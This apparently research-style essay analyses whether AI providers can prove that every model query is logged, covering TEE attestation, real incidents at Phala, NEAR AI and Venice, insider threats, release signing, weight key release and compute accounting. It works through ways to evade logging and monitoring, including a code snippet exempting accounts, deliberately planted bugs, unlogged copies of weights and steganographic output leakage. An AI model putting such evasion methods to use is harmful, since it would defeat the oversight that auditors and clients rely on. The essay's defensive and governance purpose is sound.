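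Phala runs models only in TEEs, which should have kept the prompts from the attacker. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to get in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in such a mode.

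Developers often include modes like this to test a program without all its protections. A serving stack with a logger might have a mode that skips the log, which would be useful on a test machine, but an insider could use it on a production machine to keep queries out of the log. A client would notice only if the measurement it checked covered the setting and the auditor had refused to approve the version with the mode switched on.

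In June, an attacker used a flaw in Phala's API to change other customers' confidential VMs, according to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026). Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that the attacker added a script that ran before the customer's own software and may have read decrypted secrets. Phala fixed the flaw and told the affected customers to replace their VMs. A script in that position could also interfere with a logger, so the measurement has to cover the logger and everything that runs before it.

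At NEAR AI, the fault was in software that ran inside the TEE. The company serves models with SGLang, an open-source program whose administrative functions are meant to be protected by a password. Miller found that NEAR AI's configuration never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outsider's request reach those functions, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker ran malicious code on an inference server. NEAR AI says the attacker could have observed requests, including confidential ones, as that server processed them. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users from another system.

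NEAR AI's code and settings were public, and the attack did not depend on replacing them. An attacker who slips new code into a running program can leave the measurement unchanged. If a stack were supposed to log everything, someone with the same access might be able to bypass the logger by querying the model from inside the VM. CORDE's automatic checker could miss a similar flaw in vLLM, which does the same job in CORDE.

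NEAR AI's flaw appears to have been an accident, but a provider that wanted an unlogged route could deliberately leave a similar bug in its published code and tell only a few people how to use it. The measurement would still match the published code. If an auditor later found the bug, the provider could apologise and fix it, and nobody could easily show that it had been deliberate.

Venice, a company that resells private inference, had a weakness outside the TEE. Its system encrypts prompts and replies, but a key used to encrypt the replies is sent outside that encryption, in a part of the request that Venice's own server rewrites every time. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could have substituted another key and read the replies. A researcher known as KTibow reported this in November. Four volunteer reviews since March had looked at the code in question and missed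 the weakness, including one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, who had built a tool for encrypting requests to Venice.

A log's record of who made each request could have the same weakness. If a gateway outside the TEE attached the caller's name, an insider could change it. The log would still contain every query, but an executive's questions might appear under the insurer's account. The insurer might catch this by counting its entries, but an executive who used a dormant account instead would probably escape notice. Checking the caller's signature inside the TEE would make this much harder.

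### Testing a log from outside

Moore's method works well for testing a provider's promise to keep nothing, because one stolen key is enough to show that somebody read a prompt. It is much less useful for checking whether a provider logs every query, because a query that never reached the log leaves no trace for an outsider to find.

An auditor could adapt the method by sending test queries through staff tools as well as the public API, and then looking for each one in the log. If a fault caused a share *f* of queries to bypass the log at random, the chance of finding at least one missing entry after *n* tests would be

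```
1 - (1 - f)^n
```

If a random fault leaves 1% of queries unlogged (*f* = 1%), 300 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. This would be an easy way to catch a full buffer, a forgotten test mode or a badly configured server. But no number of tests will expose an insider's private route if the test queries never take it. Somebody has to read the software to find such a route.

### Who would have to read the software?

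Most people doing this for private inference are currently volunteers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller services, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, the framework that both Phala and NEAR AI build on. He knows of no provider that pays rewards for finding flaws in this software.

The volunteers nearly found the vulnerability at NEAR AI. Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for the service, has published a review of every software image NEAR AI has released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. But it missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy.

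Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in Meta's system, eight of which might have let an attacker bypass its privacy guarantees. Cure53 (2026) tested ExpressVPN's AI service and found that the code to verify attestation signatures was missing. A client that doesn't verify signatures could accept a forged report even if the forger hasn't stolen a key. An auditor therefore has to read the program that checks the evidence as well as the software on the server.

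These privacy audits checked whether anyone could see data they should not, whereas a logging audit checks whether any reply can leave the stack before the log commits an entry. A reply that goes straight to the person who requested it doesn't threaten privacy, so a privacy reviewer could reasonably ignore a route that bypasses the log. A provider therefore could not reuse a privacy audit as evidence that it logs everything.

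The auditor would also need a reproducible build, like the one Cohere describes, to connect the source code to the measurement. Not every company provides one. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google builds the firmware for its confidential VMs with proprietary tools, and a request for a version that outsiders could reproduce was unsuccessful. An auditor could recognise the firmware's hash but not trace it to source code.

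A frontier AI company may also be unwilling to publish its serving code because it can contain valuable engineering. It could instead let an auditor read the code under a confidentiality agreement, compile it on the auditor's own machines and publish a signed list of approved measurements. The insurer would then have to trust the auditor's skill and independence, and would want to know who paid for the audit. A single insurer could hardly afford such a review, but a regulator or a group of large clients might be able to.

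The review would have to continue for as long as the service did. Teemoon's reviews covered dozens of images between July and November, which is more than one a week. Miller describes public logs of attestation certificates and code changes, which let people check later what ran on a given day. Someone has to compare those records with the list of approved versions, or an unapproved version could run for an afternoon unnoticed.

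Accepting only audited versions also causes problems during emergency fixes. NEAR AI had announced a fix across all its servers by 9 November, a day after the last reported intrusion. If its clients had accepted only audited versions, they would have refused the repaired servers until an auditor approved the new measurement. They would also have kept accepting the vulnerable version unless the auditor had withdrawn its approval at once.

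## What can a provider's own staff still do to an attested stack?

Attestation limits the people who run a provider's servers much more than the people who decide what software those servers run. Suppose the insurer's provider has built the stack described so far. A confidential VM holds the model and the logger, a ledger in a separate TEE has to commit each entry before the reply leaves, and the insurer's program checks both before it sends a letter. Employees in six jobs could still try to get an answer without creating a log entry, or to hide an entry afterwards.

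| Role | What attestation and the TEE block | What they only make visible | What they leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | Reading the VM's memory through the host's software | A swapped server, if someone keeps a list of approved chips | Unplugging machines; attacks on the memory hardware |
| Site reliability engineer | Logging in to the VM, if its software has no login | Starting a machine with different software or a different ledger | Shutting the ledger down or cutting off access to it |
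| Serving-software developer | Passing off changed code as the approved version | Each change, as a new measurement | Hiding a bypass in code that reviewers approve |
| Release signer | Making a new version match an old measurement | Approval of a bad release, if approvals are public | Approving it anyway, for clients who accept any signed version |
| Security administrator | Copying keys that exist only inside a TEE | Changes to access rules that the measurement covers | Issuing accounts; deciding who may read the log |
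| Executive | Nothing directly | An order that requires a new release | Instructing, rewarding or dismissing all the others |

*Kettle* (2026), which describes a way of building software inside a TEE, has a typical threat model. It covers access through software by an administrator, a data-centre technician or an employee using the cloud company's tools, but excludes anyone who probes the processor or puts a device on the memory bus. A technician with the host's administrator password therefore sees only ciphertext, but one who can open the case might do much more, as the attacks on server memory showed.

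Site reliability engineers, who keep a service running, normally have very broad access. In an ordinary cloud service, they can open a remote shell on live servers during an outage, and Apple notes that limits on such access are hard to enforce while someone is using it. An engineer can also choose which ledger a machine writes to, which is a start-up setting in Shiina and colleagues' CORDE. The insurer's program would refuse a machine set to an unfamiliar ledger, but a colleague who wanted to keep queries out of the main log could skip that check, and nobody would have to release new software.

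The executive probably has no password to any of these machines and does not need one.

### The case that attestation constrains staff

Apple requires "no privileged runtime access" on its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers. They must have no special interface that would let Apple's engineers bypass the privacy guarantees, even in a severe outage, and no way to add one while a server is running. The servers therefore have no shell or debugger. According to Apple's June 2026 audit report, a server also enters a Restricted Execution Mode before it handles any user data. In this mode only processes with a predefined policy can run, which blocks debugging and administrative commands. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has also released the source code of the component that filters the logs leaving a server.

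Smaller companies can do much of this too. jer and extro write that the machine behind the solstone journal app has no remote login and no agent through which the cloud company could send it commands, so the app's own developers cannot log in.

If a provider applied the same rule to a stack that logs queries, an engineer could no longer turn off the logger with a typed command. Someone would have to write a new version, build it, get it approved and install it, which would produce a new measurement. Outsiders could then notice an otherwise silent change of policy. The tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let researchers list the releases, check that the release log is consistent, download the programs and boot a release on a Mac.

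Public visibility also helps honest employees refuse improper orders. A developer can tell a chief executive that the change would show up in public, which is easier than saying "I don't think we should". Few executives could write and install the change themselves, so the need for several willing employees is probably a large part of the protection.

Dividing the work between companies restricts staff further. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some PCC workloads on Google's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, so Google's engineers run the machines but cannot change the software on them unnoticed. Besides using the confidential VM to keep those engineers out, Apple wants outsiders to be able to inspect the firmware and the host's software. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil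 and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that the two companies developed an open-source host stack for this purpose. Evidence about components that could leak user data must come from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### What Apple's auditors examined

In its opinion in the June report, the accounting firm Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls over "provisioning" were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Provisioning means checking a new PCC server and issuing the certificate it needs before users' devices will send it data. Members of three Apple teams must take part each time. A program runs five checks on every server, and the procedure also confirms that the offline signing devices have issued no certificates outside provisioning sessions. These controls would make it hard for a lone employee to enrol a rogue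 server.

The audit barely covers the other jobs in the table. Ernst & Young gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. It also did not test physical security at the three companies that house some of Apple's servers. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. All three teams in the quorum work for Apple, so an executive with authority over them could instruct them all. Only Apple's management, its enterprise customers and members of a security research programme may rely on the report, so the insurer might not be entitled to use it.

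Access that a provider has officially removed may still be possible. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in a server's start-up checks that let him write files with the highest privileges and divert data about AI requests.

### The case that it leaves staff in charge

A developer could exempt an account from logging with a few lines:

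```
if caller in exempt_accounts:
    send(reply)
else:
    commit(entry)
    send(reply)
```

The new version has a new measurement, but this doesn't prevent the change if the provider also chooses the reference value. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes an arrangement in which a client accepts any hash signed with an approved key. Such a client would accept the new version automatically, much as Cohere's proxy installs any validly signed policy. Apple's arrangement with Google has the same gap, since a device that accepts only what Apple approves is protected from Google's staff but not from Apple's.

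The exemption could be even harder to spot if the list of exempt accounts were stored outside the measured code, as Kubernetes' policy file can be. A security administrator could then add an executive's account without changing the measurement.

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, describes a similar attack on privacy. A provider, perhaps under pressure from a government, sends one user to a version that secretly forwards their messages. The version is attested, validly signed and presented as a security update, and the user cannot detect the forwarding because the replies look the same. The insurer would also be unable to tell if somebody else's queries were exempted from logging, because its own receipts would keep arriving.

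Closed code makes this worse. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that a client who can see neither the source nor the compiled program has to trust whoever supplied the hash, usually the developer.

Published designs describe fairly openly what a provider's staff can still do. In CORDE, the provider sets the service's policy and publishes the expected measurements. jer and extro admit that they control the single boundary holding every key that signs solstone's public records, and that no outsider has yet audited the design or rebuilt the software.

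Attestation is a real obstacle to a technician or engineer acting alone, but a weak one to whoever controls releases. Four changes could reduce the provider's control over releases.

### Several signers for each release

The provider could require two out of three people to sign each release before clients accept it. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) considers whether such a rule would have stopped two past attacks. In the first, someone using the name Jia Tan became a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a common compression tool, and put a backdoor in it. A second signer might have stopped that. In the second, attackers tampered with SolarWinds' build system, so honest signers would have approved the compromised software.

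Signers can protect themselves against a tampered build by compiling the source on their own machines and comparing hashes. They also have to read the source, because the hashes will match even if the source itself exempts an account from logging.

It matters a great deal who the signers are. If a release needs *k* signatures and the provider employs *s* of the signers, the provider can release whatever it likes when

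```
s ≥ k
```

If two of the three signers are employees, an executive can order both to sign and doesn't need the outsider's signature. The executive has to persuade at least one outsider if only one signer is an employee.

The provider might need to ship an urgent patch when the outside signers are unavailable, so it will want a rule that lets its own staff sign alone in an emergency. An executive who wanted to exempt some queries from logging could then call that change an emergency.

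### A public log of releases, with a delay

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a Code Transparency Service, a public ledger of signed statements about software. Clients refuse any version without a receipt from the ledger. The service can reject a release that breaks a stated policy, such as a requirement to store a copy of the build materials somewhere the provider doesn't control. Their prototype could register 1,550 statements a second, far more than any provider's releases would need.

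The ledger would show which provider signed a release with an exempt account, but it would not stop that release from running. Its designers rely on deterrence and reject making every user finish reviewing code before a patch goes out. They note that cloud services often update weekly and that serious flaws can survive years of review. This approach is reasonable for protecting privacy at a company that wants to keep its customers, but it does less to deter someone who plans to seize power within a week.

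A waiting period would give reviewers a chance to find the exemption before any client used that version. For example, the insurer's program could accept a release only after it had been in the log for seven days. Reviewers would need the code during that week, and Apple's 90-day limit for publishing its programs does not guarantee that they would have it.

The delay gives no protection if nobody reads the releases, or if reviewers see the exemption and agree to keep quiet. The log's operator could also help the provider by backdating an entry or showing the insurer a different log from the one reviewers see. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) therefore recommends that a party independent of both the provider and the reviewers maintain the log, and that others monitor it for inconsistencies.

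Emergency patches are the hardest case for this remedy. NEAR AI announced its fix on 9 November, and a seven-day delay would have kept clients off the repaired servers until about 16 November. The *Transparency Framework* suggests that a provider could release a patch at once with a signed promise that an outside reviewer will certify it by a stated date. Reviewers could also read just the changes. A three-day deadline would give an executive up to three days of unlogged access, although the code would remain as evidence.

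Old versions need an end date too. When jer and extro released a new image in November, the previous one, which had two security flaws, kept serving users while their apps updated. An insider who knew how to use such a flaw to get around a logger could do so during the overlap. A client could insist on Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' receipts, which can show that a release was still the newest one a day ago. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests that two parties could separately approve each version, and that the old version's authorisation should end as its remaining requests finish. It leaves the effect of the resulting pauses to future work.

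### Reference values from an outside auditor

The insurer's program could use an auditor's list of approved measurements instead of the provider's. An executive who wanted an openly exempt account would then have to corrupt or mislead the auditor. The *Transparency Framework* warns that outside reviewers can depend on the company they review. A consultant may want the next contract, and even a large customer has business ties to its supplier. Requiring approval from two auditors the provider does not pay would make corruption harder, but it would also double the work.

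Imamura proposes to replace some of the auditor's judgement with software, so that a provider can keep its code secret. One TEE compiles the source and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the compiled program's measurement. Another TEE runs auditing tools on the same source and signs the results. The client checks that both statements refer to the same source and build settings, and that the program's measurement matches the running server's. Imamura treats the developer as the adversary, which fits the concern about privileged staff.

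The prototype covers only the auditing half, and it runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, on Python scripts. Bandit would probably miss the exempt account, because the exemption is an ordinary condition in otherwise tidy code. A tool that checked whether every reply follows a commit would be much more useful. The developer can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises clients to specify which audit they require. A neutral company should host the machines, because a developer with physical access might forge the results.

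Automated audits would at least help with urgent patches. CORDE's checker took less than eight minutes, and a provider could rerun a tool like that at any hour. A human auditor might take days to review a fix and would be under pressure to approve it without checking it carefully.

### Splitting the keys to the log

The provider's staff should not be able to decide alone who reads the log or changes its rules. The Confidential Consortium Framework, on which CORDE's ledger runs, lets a group of members vote on such decisions. It also supports recovery shares, pieces of a key that members can use together to restore a ledger after a disaster. Shiina and colleagues do not assume that these shares are used. If a provider did use them, it would matter whether its employees held enough shares to restore the ledger without anyone else.

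*TeeDAO* (2026) describes a committee of servers that hold shares of secrets inside several types of TEE. If each server also belonged to a different organisation, neither one company nor a flaw in one maker's chips could expose the key on its own.

Suppose five outside bodies hold shares of the key that decrypts the log, and any three can use it. Three bodies acting together could secretly read the insurer's letters. They could also block an investigation by refusing to help, since the other two couldn't decrypt the log without a third share. The provider should hold no shares, because with two of the five it would need only one ally to do either.

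If the committee also approves changes to the ledger's software, it could be slow to approve a fix for a serious flaw. Until it did, the provider might have to keep running the flawed version or stop the ledger, and the stack can't answer queries without committing entries to the ledger. That would give the provider a strong commercial reason to keep an override. Splitting the keys also protects only entries already in the log, not queries that never reached it.

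### An executive orders an unlogged route

A provider's chief executive could tell the head of the serving team to set up an administrator account whose queries leave no record, and say that this is to protect trade secrets.

In a stack with none of the four remedies, a developer adds the exemption that afternoon. The provider's build system compiles the new version, and an employee who signs several releases a week signs this one without reading it. On Tuesday an engineer installs it. The insurer's program downloads the new reference value, finds that it matches, sends letter number 4,213, and gets a receipt as usual. The executive spends the rest of the week asking the model for a plan, and the next release removes the exemption. Perhaps three employees knew. An investigator who later found the old measurement could prove that a different version had run, but would need the source code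 to learn what was different, and the queries would be gone.

Suppose the provider has adopted all four. Two of three signers must sign each release, and only one of the three is an employee. The release waits seven days in a public log, with its source code stored where reviewers can read it. Clients accept only measurements that an auditor has approved, and five outside bodies share the key to the log. In an emergency, a signed release can skip the delay and the audit, but expires after three days unless the auditor approves it.

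The developer writes the same lines on Monday, and the employee signs. Both outside signers compile the source, see the exemption and refuse. To get further, the executive has to persuade one of them to sign and the auditor to approve, then hope that nobody reads the log for a week. If the auditor refuses, the insurer's program will not send letters to any server running the new version. The executive doesn't need help from the bodies that hold the log's key, because there will be no entry to decrypt. If the executive gave up and used an ordinary logged account, the company could not stop those bodies from reading the entries.

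The executive would do better to disguise the exemption as a mistake, or to put it in a genuine emergency patch that the signers have two hours to read. Either might work, but both need a skilled developer who will keep quiet, and investigators could still study the code later.

The easiest approach would be to have an engineer install the exempt version on a separate machine and leave the public stack unchanged. Release controls work because clients reject software without the required approvals, but the executive's laptop would accept the exempt version anyway.

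## Can anyone show that the model does not also run somewhere unlogged?

A separate server for the executive bypasses the log because no client will ask it for an attestation. Setting one up would not be hard. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. An employee could copy them to a spare server with eight B200 GPUs, install ordinary serving software without a logger and give the executive the address.

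To show that it logs every use of the model, the provider would have to make the weights unusable on other machines or let outsiders verify what its other machines are doing.

### Weights that only a logging stack can decrypt

Key release is the most promising way to make stray copies useless. The provider stores the weights encrypted, and a key service gives the decryption key only to machines whose attestation passes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design for this. (Pattern Labs, a security company, now calls itself Irregular.) The design protects weights from theft, but it could also enforce logging if the key service accepted only the measurements of stacks that log. It would work like this:

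1. The provider encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts, or wraps, the data key with a second key that stays in the key service.
2. A server starts a TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The TEE generates a temporary key pair and gets an attestation report that contains the public key.
4. The TEE sends the report and the wrapped data key to the key service over an encrypted connection.
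5. The key service checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with its policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The TEE decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering queries.

The employee's spare server would fail at step 5, leaving the employee with only a terabyte of ciphertext. Without a TEE, the server has no report to send, and if it has a TEE but no logger, its measurement is wrong. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that anyone trying to steal weights from such a system has to break the same protections that guard users' queries.

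Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with Tinfoil on an open-source version. The provider ships the model as an encrypted software image and releases the key after attestation. Red Hat presents this as development work, not a supported product.

The answer depends largely on who controls the key service. Using one run by a cloud company is most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit its access policy can give themselves the key. In their example, an attacker does this with a stolen administrator account. An executive could also tell the administrator to do it. Moving the key service to the provider's own machines protects the weights from the cloud company, but not from the provider.

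The third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, which generates the key and never releases it. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this. It is harder to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service may have to stay running to keep its key. But a client could then attest the key service too and check which stacks its policy allows. Changes to that policy would need the same outside approval as software releases; otherwise staff could add a stack without a logger.

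Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging each time the key service is used to decrypt the weights. This log would be far shorter than a log of queries. If a provider had 2,000 servers and restarted each one weekly, an auditor would have about 2,000 entries a week to match with known machines.

When an old version of the stack turns out to have a flaw, the provider has to remove that version from the policy. Otherwise, an insider could use it to obtain the key and then bypass the logger.

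A forged attestation would also do more lasting damage with the key service than with a client. The provider would have to forge fresh evidence each time the insurer's program requested it, but a single forgery accepted by the key service would let the provider keep the data key and decrypt that copy of the weights on any machine. The log would show only one more release to an apparently approved stack.

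### Staff who need the weights elsewhere

Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries. They leave out backups, training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. That is sensible in a paper about serving, but staff are most likely to handle the weights directly during the activities it leaves out.

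Training is the biggest difficulty because it creates the weights. If it takes place outside a TEE, the weights exist unencrypted before the provider can lock them. The paper suggests either hardening the training servers and destroying the unencrypted copy afterwards, or training inside a TEE. Destroying that copy is good practice, but no measurement or receipt can show that nobody duplicated it beforehand.

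Training inside a TEE could give an outsider evidence about the model's entire history. But it is harder than attested serving, because frontier training uses many servers and confidential mode makes it harder to move data between them. The small overheads that vendors report for serving may not apply to training.

Fine-tuning produces new weights that are just as useful to an insider as the originals. An attested fine-tuning program could receive the key and encrypt the new weights before outputting them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system in which the provider records fine-tuning and inference in blocks, and the client recomputes selected blocks inside a TEE. A client could use it to confirm that the provider did the fine-tuning it claimed, but not that the provider did nothing else with the weights.

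Evaluation is easier to log than interpretability research. Testers mostly send prompts and read replies, so they can use a stack that logs, even for a version without safety filters. Interpretability researchers need the model's internal values, which they often extract with newly written code. Code that runs next to decrypted weights could copy them or use them to answer queries without a log entry, and an auditor could hardly approve every experiment in advance. The provider could offer most researchers a fixed set of measured tools and give a few people wider access, but each exception would create a possible way to run the model without logging.

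Key release also does nothing about copies of the model made before encryption began, which might be on backup drives, on old training servers or with a cloud partner. The provider can search for these copies, but it cannot prove that it found them all. They become less attractive as newer models overtake them. A more drastic remedy would be chips that can run a model only with a receipt from the log. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss similar "compliance-locked" chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but expect them to be very hard to secure.

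### Accounting for the chips

If unencrypted weights might be in circulation, an auditor can examine how the provider's chips have been used. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator declares its work and a verifier checks the declarations and compares the total with the chips' capacity. If little capacity is left over, those chips could not also have done a large secret training run. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as medium and expect it to take less than a year to develop.

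Applied to logging, the calculation would be:

```
unexplained compute = capacity - logged queries - declared training and research
```

All of these quantities are uncertain. A fleet's nominal capacity can be much larger than the compute it delivers. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) cites six months of records from 155,410 Alibaba GPUs, in which safety reserves helped keep allocation to 68%. Declared work is also hard to count. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so in Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared as 10^25 operations actually performs 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues note that Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. Balancing the total to within 1% would be a very good result for an auditor.

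Even 1% leaves a lot of room. The numbers in this example are invented:

```
fleet:                      100,000 GPUs
measurement error:          1%, or 1,000 GPUs
one copy of the model:      8 GPUs, producing 5,000 tokens per second
hidden within the error:    125 copies, producing 625,000 tokens per second
```

Those 125 copies could generate 54 billion tokens a day. An executive who sent 5,000 queries in a week and got 2,000-token responses would need 10 million tokens, which one copy produces in about 33 minutes. That uses 4.4 of the fleet's 16.8 million GPU-hours for the week, so the 1% error could hide about 38,000 times that much use.

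Heavier use might also escape notice. A thousand AI agents that each produced 50 tokens per second continuously would need ten copies of the model, or 0.08% of the fleet. The hidden work would exceed the error only if there were more than 12,500 such agents. Compute accounting could therefore limit the size of a secret AI workforce, but it would be almost useless against one person using the model to plan a coup or a fraud.

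Measuring for longer would help only if the errors were random. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assumed a perfect power meter and calculated how much hidden computation it could still miss. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. In words, their energy limit is:

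```
                        declared operations × range of energy per operation
                        + uncertainty in overhead energy
hidden operations  ≤    ---------------------------------------------------
                        lowest energy per hidden operation
```

In measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, an operation in one 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data. A hidden 8-bit operation could add as little as 0.51 picojoules. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

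With both limits applied, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. This worst case may not be achievable, but the researchers built a schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. They could lower the bound to 0.059 only by assuming, among other things, that the verifier could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's clock. That is still almost six times the 1% in the example, and it applies to a single GPU, with no bound offered for a whole data centre.

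A sensor may be better at recognising the type of work than the amount. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of one H200 GPU and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling). The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, typically within three seconds.

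An insider's unlogged questions would probably look like permitted work, though, because the GPU would still be processing prompts and generating text. Kimpson tested for hidden training, not for extra inference. The operator can also corrupt the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 in those recordings, the detector missed one kind of disguised training entirely and gave no sign of a fault.

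An inventory might work better than a total. Every H100 has its own factory key, so an auditor with the purchase records could request an attestation from each of the 100,000 GPUs at a random time. Any GPU that didn't return one would have to be switched off or assigned to a declared research job. The employee's spare server would then show up as eight missing GPUs, however inaccurate the power meter was. This would fail if the provider had bought or rented chips the auditor didn't know about.

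Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from undeclared work in known ones. They are also concerned with thousands of chips running for months, so their methods could work as intended and still miss a single server.

### Checking what leaves the building

Answers have to leave the data centre to reach an executive working from a laptop elsewhere. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on a data centre's outside connections and hashes all the data passing through. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. Splitters in the optical cables let the operator and the auditor each check the device, so neither has to trust the other's processor. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks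 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

An executive's queries would be a much smaller share of the traffic. At 10,000 replies per second, 5,000 unlogged replies in a week would be fewer than one in a million, and 3,200 random checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. The auditor would do better to have software match every outgoing reply with a log entry.

Text is also easy to smuggle out because it takes up little space. A 2,000-word plan is about 12 kilobytes. Because GPUs round numbers slightly differently, a checker cannot always tell exactly which words a model should have produced, and an operator could use that uncertainty to hide a message in the output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send the plan in about 2.4 milliseconds. If the operator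 could signal only by faking hardware failures, at about 1,000 bits a day, sending the plan would take about three months.

More exact replay would shrink the larger of these channels. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of language models on four types of NVIDIA GPU. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their device, but they expect a small team to need a few months to build it. Their design also assumes that the monitored cables are the only way out of the building, so someone reading the answer off a screen inside would defeat it.

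### Why auditing the public API does not help

Auditors can already test, with fairly little overhead, whether a provider runs the model it advertises. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to catch a provider that substitutes a smaller model or uses less precise arithmetic to save money, or that overstates the number of tokens.

The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its full-precision model. As it answers queries, it commits to the scores the model gave each possible next token. The auditor sends queries that look like any other customer's, then asks the provider to prove how far those scores were from the ones the full-precision model would have given. A substituted model produces much larger differences than rounding does. The proof doesn't reveal the weights. The system reduces throughput by about 1%.

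The number of audits depends on how often the provider cheats. In Guo and colleagues' example, the provider cheats on 10% of queries and each audit of a bad reply has only a 1% chance of exposing it. The auditor then needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of catching the provider:

```
1 - (1 - 0.10 × 0.01)^3,000 = 95%
```

These audits cannot find the executive's private server, because none of the auditor's queries go there. Guo and colleagues also assume a provider that cheats to save or make money, whereas a secret copy costs money to run and may be identical to the advertised model.

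In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, an isolated server reruns a sample of queries from the provider's log. This check covers every client's logged traffic, but again not the executive's server.

### What evidence would be enough, and who could collect it?

No single piece of evidence would show that every use of a model is logged, and the kinds that come closest require access that clients don't have.

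| Evidence | Who could collect it | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key goes only to stacks that log | An auditor, if outsiders control the policy | Unencrypted copies, forged attestations | Reference design |
| Training took place inside a TEE | An auditor involved from the start | Attacks on the hardware | Outside the reference design |
| Every chip is attested, switched off or declared | Inspectors with purchase records | Chips they don't know about | Inspections are possible now |
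| Power and network measurements fit the declared work | Inspectors with their own sensors | Small amounts of inference | Tests on single GPUs; network device not yet built |
| Staff report no unlogged copies | A regulator or other outside body | A small, loyal group | Possible now |

The insurer's program could attest the stack and perhaps the key service, but it couldn't enter a data centre or question an employee. A private auditor could, but only where the provider allowed it. Chip makers and cloud companies know who bought or rented their hardware, and a government could require them to tell inspectors.

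*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require inspectors to continuously verify how declared data centres used their chips. Any chips they could not adequately check would have to be switched off. The draft compares this with American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless federal inspectors are present.

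Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a finding that the most demanding level of AI audit, with short-notice inspections and monitoring designed to detect deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A government's inspectors would be a poor choice if the suspected insider were one of its officials, so inspectors from several independent bodies would be safer.

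Employees may be the best source of evidence about a secret copy as small as one server. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up. They suggest that relevant staff regularly visit a building the inspectors control, always for the same length of time, so that the company can't tell who reported something. But a secret copy might need only two or three people, whom the executive would choose for their loyalty.

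A provider with an existing model could support only a limited claim. It might say that since 1 March every machine that received the model's key has run a stack that logs queries, that it trained the model outside a TEE, and that 40 researchers have had access to unencrypted weights. To make a credible claim about all use, the provider would probably have to train a new model inside TEEs and let inspectors count its chips.

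## Would clients refuse a provider that offers no such proof?

A provider would probably go to the trouble of offering such proof only if it would otherwise lose something, most obviously its clients. The insurer could announce that it will send no more letters until the provider proves it logs every query, but the insurer would then give up a useful service for very little in return.

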